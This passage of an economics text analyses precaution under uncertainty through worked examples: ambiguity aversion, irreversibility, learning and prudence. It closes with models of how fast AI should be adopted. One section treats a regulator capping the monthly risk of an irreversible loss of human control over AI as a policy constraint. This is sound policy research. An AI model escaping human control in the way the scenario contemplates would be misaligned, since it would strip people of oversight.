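Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005. Their decision-maker calculates the expected result under each possible probability, then averages these results with extra weight on the bad ones. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and a person applies the extra weight by averaging the cubes of the expected losses. This person would pay up to 15.9 for the safeguard. If the possible probabilities narrow to 8% and 12%, the person would pay only up to 10.4. At a price of 15, the person would therefore buy the safeguard in the first case but not the second, the same choices as under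 the worst-case rule.

Ambiguity aversion can strengthen or weaken the case for a precaution. Snow (2011) found that it raises both precautions that shrink a loss and those that make it less likely, but Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) gave conditions under which it lowers the second kind. The effect depends partly on whether the precaution also reduces the ambiguity. Suppose the possible loss is 100 and its probability is somewhere between 0% and 20%. Halving that probability lowers the expected loss by 10 in the worst case but by only 5 at the central estimate, so someone who plans for the worst case values the measure twice as highly as someone who uses the central estimate. If the probability is instead between 5% and 25%, and a measure lowers it by 5 percentage points wherever it lies in that range, the measure is worth 5 to both. Treich (2010) found that ambiguity aversion generally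 raises what people will pay for a lower chance of death, though his numerical example suggested a small effect.

### When a worst-case chooser would rather not know

Worst-case rules have an awkward consequence for information. Suppose the probability of the loss is known to be exactly 10%, so someone following such a rule does not buy the safeguard at a price of 15. A free test then becomes available that is equally likely to read red or green, but nobody knows how the reading relates to the hazard. The probability of the loss might be 20% after red and 0% after green, the reverse, or 10% after both.

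After either a red or a green reading, the probability could be anything from 0% to 20%, so the chooser buys the safeguard for 15. Before the test, the expected cost of going without the safeguard is 10, so the chooser would pay up to 5 to avoid seeing the result.

This illustrates the objection that such rules can be inconsistent over time and can give information a negative value. Before the test, the chooser wants to leave the safeguard off whatever the reading, but afterwards wants it on. Committing in advance to leave it off would avoid the cost, but the chooser would then have to go against the rule once the reading arrives. Good's theorem rules out this behaviour for someone with a single prior who minimises expected cost. That person would average over what red might mean, stay at 10% and leave the safeguard off.

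The objection shows that someone who follows a worst-case rule may add a precaution after a test simply because the result is unclear, even if it revealed nothing alarming. It does not show that worst-case rules are useless.

### A guarantee that must hold if safety research is weak

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the pace of AI development. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI under a ceiling, and to delay no advance in capability by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection each month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan requires both promises to hold at the lowest value that the regulator can't rule out.

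Gan's figures describe a scenario, and he calls its magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". He takes most of them from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, unregulated AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. An AI developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer normally devotes half of it to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. A month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of all later risk if productivity is at Gan's central value of 1. Devoting all computing power to safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Gan also assumes the developer follows the rules.

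The final model's risk, before any safety research, would be about 57 times the ceiling. At a productivity of 1, the fastest possible research takes 17.2 months to bring it down to the ceiling. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay, so research can finish in time only if its productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. Below that, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

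A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the developer must also use computing power to build the models. Gan proposes devoting a full year to safety research and then following the original development path a year late. By then the developer has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its total instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

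These bounds depend on early safety research continuing to protect later models. If half of the knowledge from that research stops being useful as models grow more capable, the plan needs a productivity above 1. Gan notes that the bounds stay the same if the 75% figure is replaced with probabilities of catastrophe around 5% to 10%, the medians in surveys of AI researchers. But they stay the same only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator that kept the original ceiling would need less safety research.

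Stronger evidence about productivity reduces what customers lose under the promises. If the regulator can rule out only values below 0.69, customers get no service from the developer for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If it can rule out values below 1, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of dedicated safety research, and they lose 4.1%. The river town dredged more after learning that its dredging worked as designed, because it could expect more protection from each unit for the same money. Gan's regulator instead requires less safety research after good evidence, because it aims for a fixed ceiling and can reach it with less research.

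The saving comes with more risk. If productivity is in fact 1, the cheaper plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, while the plan designed for a productivity of 0.69 would have left 2%. The regulator keeps its promises under either plan, but the better evidence allows it to give up the margin of safety that the more cautious plan happened to include.

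## How the prospect of later information changes precaution now

A town that expects results from a ten-year river survey must still decide what to do this year, and the prospect of those results can change its decision. If it can easily correct today's choice later, it may put off an expensive precaution, but if the harm would be permanent, it may avoid the risk until it knows more. The prospect comparison is between the choice a planner makes today when expecting evidence and the choice the planner would make if none were coming.

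### The irreversibility effect

Suppose the town can drain an upstream marsh and farm the land. The farm would earn 1 this year. Over all later years it would be worth +3 or −3 with equal probability, depending on how much flood water the marsh has been holding back. Nobody can restore the marsh afterwards. Courbage and colleagues use these payoffs to illustrate irreversible projects in general.

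If the town will never learn which case holds, draining the marsh is worth 1 + ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 1. Leaving it alone is worth 0, so the town should drain it. Now suppose the town will learn the answer from a study next year. It can leave the marsh alone this year, give up the immediate gain of 1, and drain only if the later value turns out to be +3. That plan is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the town should wait.

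Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of choice for projects with environmental costs. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold for a planner who cares only about expected benefits, so the case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

The case for waiting depends on irreversibility and on learning, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If the town could restore the marsh at no cost, it would drain now, collect the 1, and restore the marsh after bad news, for a total of 2.5. If restoring the marsh cost k, draining now would be worth 2.5 − k/2, so waiting would be better only if k were above 2. The study also has to be fairly accurate. If it gives the right answer with probability q, waiting is worth 3(2q − 1)/2,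 which exceeds 1 only when q is above five-sixths.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until information arrives. Here it is 1.5, because the study raises the value of leaving the marsh alone this year from 0 to 1.5. If a planner subtracts this from the benefit of draining now, the ordinary cost-benefit rule gives the right answer, which is to wait, since 1 − 1.5 is negative. With the study coming, the farm must earn more than 1.5 this year, rather than just more than 0, to justify draining now.

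The value of the study's information is 0.5, because the study raises the town's expected benefit from 1 to 1.5. The quasi-option value is larger than this because it measures the gain for a town that leaves the marsh alone this year, which an uninformed town would not have done. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of information bounds the quasi-option value when the choice is all or nothing, and that some of his conclusions need changing when a planner can develop part of the land.

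### Epstein's theorem

To handle partial choices and partial information, let x be the exposure that the planner accepts today and u(x) its immediate benefit. Evidence then arrives and leaves the planner with a posterior π. The planner chooses a later action y, and the hazard size θ determines the later payoff v(x, y, θ). The best later result is

J(x, π) = max over y of E[v(x, y, θ)],

where the average uses the probabilities in π. Write J_x for the marginal future value of exposure, meaning the change in J from one more unit of x. This is usually negative. The best exposure today satisfies

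u′(x) + E[J_x(x, π)] = 0,

where E now averages over the posteriors that the evidence might produce.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that better future information lowers today's exposure x if the marginal value of exposure, J_x, is concave in the posterior beliefs π, and raises it if J_x is convex in π. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because better information spreads out the posteriors without changing their average. The best attainable expected payoff, J, is always convex in π, which is why free information never hurts a lone planner, but this does not determine whether J_x is concave or convex.

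To apply the theorem to the marsh, suppose the town can drain any share x. Draining an extra unit of land earns 3 − 3x this year, because the town drains the best land first. Later it can drain more but can't restore any. Let m be the later value of a fully drained marsh, as the town expects it after the study. If m is positive, the town will drain the rest anyway, so draining more today adds nothing to the later payoff. If m is negative, the town will drain no more, but it can't undo what it drained today, so each extra unit adds m. The marginal future value of draining today is therefore the smaller of 0 and m. This is concave in beliefs, so the study should make the town drain less.

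If there is no study, m stays at 0 and the town drains the whole marsh. If the study is perfect, m will be +3 or −3, the average marginal future value is −1.5, and the town drains half the marsh. If the study is right three times in four, m will be +1.5 or −1.5, and the town drains three-quarters.

Courbage and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies whenever today's choice affects the later payoff only by limiting later options. The irreversibility effect then holds with partial information, partial irreversibility and risk-averse planners.

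### When today's exposure adds to tomorrow's damage

For many hazards, today's choice affects how much damage a given hazard does tomorrow, as well as limiting later options. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, for example, and the risk from asbestos appears to grow with the length of exposure. In such cases, beliefs affect J_x in the formula in two ways. They determine how likely each size of damage is and how far the planner cuts back later, which changes the harm from a unit emitted today. The combined function may have no consistent curvature, or one that is hard to work out, so Epstein's theorem often gives no usable answer.

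Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In their model, a country emits x now and y later, and its total payoff is

u₁(x) + u₂(y) − θ·d(δx + y),

where δ is the share of today's emissions that remains in the air and d is the damage function. They derived a condition of their own under which the irreversibility effect does hold. But when the benefits and the damage are quadratic, the prospect of learning raises emissions today.

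A numerical example shows why. Suppose emitting e in either period brings a benefit of 10e − e²/2, all of today's emissions stay in the air, and damage is θ/2 times the square of total emissions. The multiplier θ is 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, so its mean is 1.

| Situation | Emissions now | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
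| Learning, and the country can remove gas from the air | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Learning, and it cannot remove gas | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Irreversibility favours restraint, since it lowers today's emissions from 6 to 5. But they are still 50% higher than they would be if the country never expected to learn more about the hazard.

This is because the country can react to bad news. When it can remove gas, its total emissions are (10 + x)/(1 + m), where m is now the expected multiplier after the evidence. The marginal damage from today's emissions is then (10 + x) × m/(1 + m). Without learning, m/(1 + m) is ½. With learning, it is 0 or ¾ and averages ¼, because later cuts keep the stock small when each unit does the most harm. So J_x, the negative of this marginal damage, is convex in beliefs. Expected damage also falls, from 22.2 without learning to 12.5 with learning and no removal, even though the country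 emits more today.

In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions less now. Times Higher Education reported the research as finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that a country expecting to learn should cut emissions less than one that doesn't expect to learn. In the numerical case, the country that expects to learn and can't remove gas still emits only 5, compared with the 10 it would emit if it ignored the damage.

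### Precautions that are hard to undo

A precaution can itself be irreversible. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, describes an investment that costs 500, earns 200 at once, and later earns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chance. With a discount rate of 10% per period, investing now is worth

−500 + 200 + (½ × 1,000)/1.1 = 154.5.

Waiting a period and investing only after good news is worth (½ × 500)/1.1 = 227.3. Treich is discussing projects such as a dam or a new technology, but the 500 could also buy a flood wall that prevents damage of either 200 or 1,000. The argument for preserving the marsh would then also be an argument for delaying the wall.

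Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied both kinds of irreversibility together. A planner who expects to learn more about a pollutant may want to emit less of it today, because some environmental damage is permanent. The same planner may also want to invest less in pollution control, because the money spent on a factory filter can't be recovered if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Either effect can be stronger in Kolstad's model.

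Which of them is stronger depends partly on how much of a precaution's cost the buyer can recover. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flood hazard upstream is real. If it is real and the town has no barrier, it will do damage of 20 before engineers can finish studying it and 80 afterwards. A barrier costs the same now or after the study, but one bought after the study prevents only the later damage. The table gives the lowest expected total cost in each case, ignoring discounting.

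| Barrier | If no study is coming | If a study is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 40, no resale value | Buy now (40) | Wait (30) |
| Costs 40, resells for 30 | Buy now (40) | Buy now (25) |
| Costs 60, no resale value | Never buy (50) | Wait (40) |
| Costs 60, resells for 45 | Never buy (50) | Buy now (37.5) |

The study leads the town to delay buying the cheaper barrier if it can't resell it, but to buy the more expensive barrier if it can. Renting protection for the study period costs 15, which is worth paying only if the town will find out whether to keep the barrier. The prospect of information therefore strengthens the case for demountable barriers, temporary bans and limits on use, but may not do so for concrete walls.

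### Risk aversion against prudence

These planners all minimised expected cost or maximised expected benefit. Risk aversion complicates the decision, and so does prudence, which makes people save more when their future becomes riskier.

The prudent household described earlier declined to pay for a lower chance of loss when the payment and the possible loss fell in the same period. Prudence has the opposite effect when the household pays a period earlier. Suppose a household has 82 this year, and next year it will have 100 with a 55% chance of losing 40. It can pay 4 now to cut that chance to 45%. A risk-neutral household is indifferent, and so is one with quadratic utility. A household with logarithmic utility pays, because the measure moves expected wealth into the year when the household bears the risk. Courbage and colleagues attribute the general result, for a loss probability of one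 half, to work by Menegatti in 2009.

Gollier and colleagues combined prudence with learning in a model of a product that may be toxic. Consumers use an amount c₁ today and c₂ later. A fraction δ of today's use stays toxic, and each unit of toxic stock costs x in later consumption, where x is uncertain. Total welfare is

u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))].

Between the two periods, research produces evidence about x. If consumers use one more unit today, they can keep the toxic stock unchanged by using δ units less later. The marginal future value of today's use is therefore −δ times the expected marginal utility of later consumption. By Epstein's theorem, better research reduces today's use if it raises that expected marginal utility on average.

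The prospect of research has two opposing effects on how much of a product consumers use today. Research will let them use more later if the product proves safe and less if it proves harmful, so they expect to be better off. An extra unit of later consumption then adds less to their well-being, which leads them to use more today. This wealth effect is stronger when consumers are more risk-averse, because their marginal utility falls faster as consumption rises. But later consumption also becomes less predictable, because it will depend on what the research finds. Prudent consumers respond to this uncertainty by using less today, which is the precautionary effect.

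The usual measure of absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and the matching measure of absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, a few lines of algebra show how the two effects compare. Let z = 1 − x be the net gain from a unit of the product. Consumers choose a toxic stock of about E[z]/(A·E[z²]). Putting this into an approximation of expected marginal utility gives

E[v′] ≈ v′ × [1 − R + (P/2A)·R], where R = (E[z])²/E[z²].

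The term −R is the wealth effect, and the term with P is the precautionary effect. Better research raises R on average. This raises expected marginal utility, and so reduces today's use, only if P is greater than 2A.

This condition is hard to meet. With constant relative risk aversion γ, the ratio P/A is (γ + 1)/γ, which exceeds 2 only when γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that γ would have to be near 30 to explain the historical gap between returns on shares and on safe assets. If γ is above 1, consumers in the model use more of the suspect product today when they expect research than when they don't.

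Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) defend the older view in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*. They find that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's theorem also covers problems in which today's choice directly affects later benefits. They make an exception for cases where the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that people are reluctant to move consumption between periods. In standard models with constant relative risk aversion, this elasticity is 1/γ, so the exception applies when γ is high, as in the toxic-product model. This range includes the values of γ that economists most often use.

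The condition on prudence gives a complete answer only for utility functions whose risk tolerance, 1/A, is linear in consumption. Gollier and colleagues prove that, for any other function, better research lowers today's use for some hazards and raises it for others. The rule still holds for all of these functions if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values.

### Adding irreversibility to the toxic-product model

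Gollier and colleagues then assumed that consumers can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, so c₂ can't be negative. This constraint strengthens the case for restraint when P is at least 2A and one of their other conditions holds. When P is below 2A, the constraint and the wealth effect change the optimal precaution in opposite directions.

In their simulations, consumers have 100 of other consumption in each period, 90% of today's use stays toxic, and each unit of stock costs either 0.8 or 1.15. With no research, each value has a probability of one half. With the best research they consider, the evidence raises the probability of one value to 70%. Solving the model for these settings gives the following amounts for today's use:

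| Utility function | No research | Research, removable stock | Research, irreversible stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (γ = 0.5, P = 3A) | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1, P = 2A) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| γ = 2 (P = 1.5A) | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For the square-root case, Gollier and colleagues report a fall from 10 to 4 when the stock is removable and to less than 2 when it is irreversible. The figure of 4 is consistent with slightly weaker research, which raises the probability to 67.5%. When the exact figures are used, prudence accounts for most of the fall and irreversibility adds little.

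With γ = 2 and an irreversible stock, they found that whether better research raises or lowers today's use can depend on how good the research already is. Improving weak research slightly lowers today's use, while improving stronger research raises it. A planner in that position can't tell whether to be more careful just from expecting research to improve.

The logarithmic case may explain why prominent climate studies from the 1990s found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy, a finding that supported modest cuts in emissions. Gollier and colleagues point out that many climate models use logarithmic utility. If no irreversibility constraint ever took effect in those models, the small effect of learning could have come from the choice of utility function rather than from the climate. Gollier and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it on the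 climate models.

### Learning from losses

The condition on prudence reverses when people learn about the unknown probability of a recurring loss by seeing whether the loss happens. Gollier (2002), in *Optimal prevention of unknown risks*, asks how much people should spend on preventing such a loss. He gives mad cow disease as an example, because the public learned more about the danger from the number of people who fell ill than from progress in biology.

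In the model, each dollar of prevention reduces the possible loss by a fixed amount. After the first period, people see whether a loss has occurred, revise their estimate of its probability, and choose how much to save and how much to spend on prevention in the next period. Gollier compares them with people who are certain that the probability equals the first group's average estimate. Uncertainty about the probability raises first-period prevention if P is below 2A and lowers it if P is above 2A. With constant relative risk aversion, uncertainty therefore raises early prevention when γ is above 1. In that same range, better research increased early use of the toxic product.

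The two results fit together once one looks at how much an extra dollar is worth in the second period. Suppose each dollar of prevention removes two dollars of a large possible loss, and measure wealth so that full prevention would leave a person with exactly 1. After the person has chosen the best amount of prevention, an extra dollar has these marginal values:

| Utility function | Chance of loss 10% | 30% | 50% |
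|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| γ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The person with γ = 2 starts with an estimate of 30%. If research will show that the chance is either 10% or 50%, an extra dollar later will be worth 0.80 or 1.00, an average of 0.90, compared with 0.96 without the research. Because later wealth is worth less on average, this person gives up less today to protect it. The same calculation applies to the toxic product, because using it today reduces later consumption.

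In Gollier's model, a loss makes the person poorer and also raises the estimated probability of another loss. In the table, the value of an extra dollar rises from 0.96 towards 1.00 after a loss and falls towards 0.80 after a period without one. Prevention moves money from the case without a loss to the case with one. Learning from losses makes that transfer more valuable, so the person spends more on prevention.

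With square-root utility, both conclusions reverse. Research raises the average value of later wealth from 1.08 to 1.14, which favours restraint today. But bad news lowers the value of an extra dollar, because this person responds with so much prevention that less risk remains to save against. This makes early prevention less attractive.

So the prospect of learning does not by itself determine whether precaution now rises or falls. In Gollier's setting, saving is possible and today's choices don't add to tomorrow's hazard. He adds that if relative risk aversion is constant in this setting, information from research unrelated to the losses would not change first-period prevention.

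The effect can be large. In a version with unlimited periods, γ is 2 and each dollar of prevention removes two dollars of loss. If people know that the probability of loss is 25.5%, they leave themselves exposed to a loss equal to 50.4% of their wealth, counting future income. If the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the average is still 25.5%, but they accept a loss of only 4.5% of their wealth, as they would if they knew the probability was 48%. The effect is smaller when the two possible probabilities are closer together. With 1% and 10%, the accepted loss falls only from 104% to 97% of wealth.

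Gollier lists several simplifications in the model. It assumes that people observe losses at once, although the harm from contaminated beef or carbon dioxide can take decades to appear. It also assumes that past exposure does not build up and that people learn equally fast however well they protect themselves. The last assumption fails when learning requires exposure. His result therefore applies best to recurring accidents with prompt and visible losses, and the toxic-product model suits hazards that accumulate while researchers study them.

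### What this means for the precautionary principle

Governments wrote the precautionary principle into several treaties and laws from the mid-1980s on. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying protection that is worth its cost when damage may be serious or irreversible. France adopted a similar rule in 1995, adding that the cost must be acceptable, and put the principle into its constitution in 2005.

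Read literally, the Rio wording rules out only the argument that a government may wait simply because scientists are still unsure. The models support this, since uncertainty that research will soon resolve can be a reason to act early. With the barrier that costs 60 and resells for 45, the town should buy now because a study is coming, although it would never buy if it expected to learn nothing.

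Gollier and colleagues test a stronger version of the principle, which says that a society expecting scientific progress should take at least as much precaution today as one that expects none. This is not true in general. It holds for the marsh, where early action does permanent harm and little is lost by waiting, but it fails for a wall whose cost nobody can recover. It also fails in the warming example, even though the emissions are irreversible. A government that cites irreversibility to support early action therefore needs to compare how permanent the harm and the spending are, and consider how well it could still limit the damage after bad news.

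Even where the stronger version fails, a society may need a lot of precaution today. The prospect of information raises or lowers the amount needed, but that amount can be high to begin with. A hazard with large expected damage can justify costly measures at once, even if scientists are about to learn more about it.

Treich applies this reasoning to the ozone layer. By 1974, he writes, the international community knew that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol only in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. In 1974 the chance of a catastrophe looked small, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would probably have rejected cuts. Treich objects that such an analysis ignores the permanence of the damage, the cost of adjusting in a hurry and the likely growth of knowledge. Even an analysis that included these factors could still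 have favoured delay if early cuts had required expensive equipment that industry could not reuse. Limited, temporary restrictions, such as a ban on the uses that were easiest to replace, would have been easier to justify, because governments could have lifted them if the danger had proved small.

These models may also leave out some reasons for the precautionary principle. Gollier and colleagues suggest that it could protect the public from officials who exploit scientific uncertainty for their own ends, when citizens can't easily check what officials know. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that even where precaution is efficient, neither a competitive economy nor countries that share a global pollution problem are likely to produce it.

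## When learning about the hazard requires exposure to it

In the marsh example, the study went ahead whether or not the town drained the land. By waiting, the town gave up a year of farming but learned the answer. Other hazards can be discovered only through exposure. A company may not discover how people misuse a product until it has sold some, and a rare side effect may not appear until many people have taken a drug. For these hazards, a precaution that reduces exposure also reduces what people learn. If nobody is exposed, waiting has no quasi-option value, because no information arrives while the choice stays open.

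When learning about a hazard requires exposure to it, exposure also provides evidence for later decisions, a benefit that earlier sections left out. Whether that benefit justifies the risk depends on how much exposure it takes to learn something and on what can still be done if the hazard turns out to be large.

### When a trial is worth its risk

Suppose a town can stock its ponds with a foreign fish that eats mosquito larvae. If the fish leaves native species alone, stocking every pond is worth 10 in each of two periods. If it eats the native fish, the town loses a net 30 in each period. The town puts the chance of harm at 30%, so stocking every pond has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 per period. If the town expected to learn nothing, it would not stock any ponds.

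Now let the town stock a share s of the ponds in the first period, and suppose that even a small trial shows for certain whether the fish is harmful. The trial itself has an expected value of −2s. In the second period the town stocks every pond if the fish is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. What happens after a bad result depends on the fish:

- If the town can remove it, the losses stop and the plan is worth 7 − 2s.
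- If the town can't remove it, the trial ponds keep losing money and the plan is worth 7 − 11s.
- If the fish escapes and reaches every pond, the second-period loss is 30 however small the trial was, and the plan is worth −2 − 2s.

| Share of ponds in the trial | Fish removable | Fish stays in trial ponds | Fish spreads everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 6.5 | −2.1 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
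| 100% | 5.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

If the fish can be removed, a trial of any size is better than leaving the ponds alone. If it can't be removed but stays where the town put it, a trial is better only if it covers less than 64% of the ponds. If the fish spreads, even the smallest trial is a mistake, because stocking one pond is almost as dangerous as stocking them all. A tiny trial of a spreading fish would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%, or below about 1% if the loss were 1,000 instead of 30.

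A small trial may also reveal too little to change the town's decision. Suppose the chance of noticing a harmful fish's damage equals the share of ponds stocked. After a clean trial in 10% of the ponds, the chance that the fish is harmful falls only from 30% to 27.8%. Stocking the rest is worthwhile only if that chance is below 25%, so the town would leave them alone whatever the trial showed, and the trial would be a waste. If the fish can be removed, a trial has to cover more than 29% of the ponds to be worth anything, and stocking all of them at once is best. If the fish can't be removed, no trial is worth running, because one large enough to be informative does too much lasting damage.

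### Learning by waiting

Economists have applied this reasoning to how fast society should adopt AI, and their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence arrives with time. In their model, many sectors of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Some sectors that have already switched will then be unable to switch back. They suggest schools as an example, since schools may be unable to stop students from using language models even after it is clear that the models harm learning.

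Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology has the flaw, at the same rate however many sectors have adopted it. Early adoption therefore increases the possible damage without speeding up learning. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, they find, it should speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

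In their numerical example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if there is a flaw, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 5%. Under their formulas, 29% of sectors then use the new technology if it grows by 2.6% a year, but only 14% do if it grows by 3.8%.

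In the model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a disaster would be worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little. Private firms would adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that is disastrous for society can be profitable for the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve on this by keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

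All of this assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave experiments in a few sectors to later work.

### Learning by deployment

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces that assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing harm equals the rate of adoption, as in the second version of the fish trial. He compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone adopts AI.

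The table gives the best first-period rate of adoption in his model, with the payoffs of the fish example and no discounting. "Irreversible" means that adoption can't be reduced later. The laboratory is assumed to give a perfect answer before the second period.

| Chance of harm | No learning | From use, reversible | From use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
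| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible and evidence comes from use, full adoption can be worthwhile even when the technology has a small expected loss in the first period, because the planner learns from using it and can drop it if harm appears. With these payoffs, learning changes the choice only when the chance of harm is between 25% and 40%. Below that range the planner would adopt fully anyway, and above it the expected first-period loss exceeds the value of learning. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

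If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious, because holding back a third of adoption limits the damage if harm appears. Learning from use makes a mildly pessimistic planner less cautious, because some adoption is the only way to find out whether the rest would be safe. Laboratory evidence never gives a planner a reason to adopt early. If adoption is irreversible, it gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

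The case for speed therefore depends on whether use produces evidence that waiting and testing can't, and whether someone can act on that evidence. Gans adds that a regulator who discovers harm needs an alternative to switch to, and he favours public funding for AI designs that the market neglects. He also finds that when adoption is reversible, measures that reduce the damage weaken the reason to adopt early to learn, because they leave less harm to discover and avoid.

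### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting at a given scale. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. Learning by scaling up risks locking in a dangerous technology, because scale can't be reduced, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

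The firm decides how fast to scale up the technology, and a regulator can tax or restrict it. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best for society in the worst case, and they find that it is an adaptive cap on scale. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, raising it faster or slower depending on what it learns.

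If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than putting the technology exactly where the regulator would, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit achieves this guarantee. A firm that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done, and a firm that stays below it must have private evidence of danger or expect to learn something that makes waiting worthwhile. The model assumes that, compared with society, the firm gains at least as disproportionately from success or suffers no more from failure. Anything that persuades such a firm to slow down is therefore, on average, good for society too.

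With the irreversible technology in the table and a 26% chance of harm, a regulator would adopt 47% at first and then 100% if no harm appeared. A firm that bore only half of any net loss would adopt about 95% at once. Under a speed limit based on the regulator's plan, the firm would stop at 47%, but it could still stop earlier if its own engineers found a serious flaw.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace. That matters for governments that can't bind their successors. Both results require the firm to know at least as much as the regulator and to be no more cautious than society. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and enforce the cap. The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be, which depends on people's beliefs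 about the danger, and those may be disputed. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling can allow time to develop protections, and that their results still hold if a dangerous technology could become safe over time.

### Finding a threshold by approaching it

In the examples so far, exposure reveals whether a technology is harmful at all. When a hazard has an unknown threshold, such as the depth at which seawater enters the coastal town's aquifer, each step toward it reveals only whether that step was safe. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a planner who doesn't know how much warming would change the climate system permanently. The planner gives equal probability to every temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C, which put the expected threshold at 2.5°C in 2005.

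Each rise in temperature that doesn't cross the threshold rules out the temperatures already passed and makes each remaining one more likely to be the threshold. At the 2005 temperature, another tenth of a degree has a 2.8% chance of crossing it. If the world warms another 2°C without crossing it, the expected threshold rises to 3.5°C. But the next tenth of a degree then has a 6.5% chance of crossing it, because the same total probability covers a shorter range. A planner can therefore learn that the threshold is higher than expected and still have more reason to stop further warming.

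Lemoine and Traeger find that if the planner could control temperature directly, the best policy would eventually hold it for a long time at the highest level known to be safe. In their full model, warming lags behind emissions, and holding temperature constant would require large changes in policy from one period to the next, so the best path has a peak instead of a plateau. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), the published version, reports that possible tipping points lower the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

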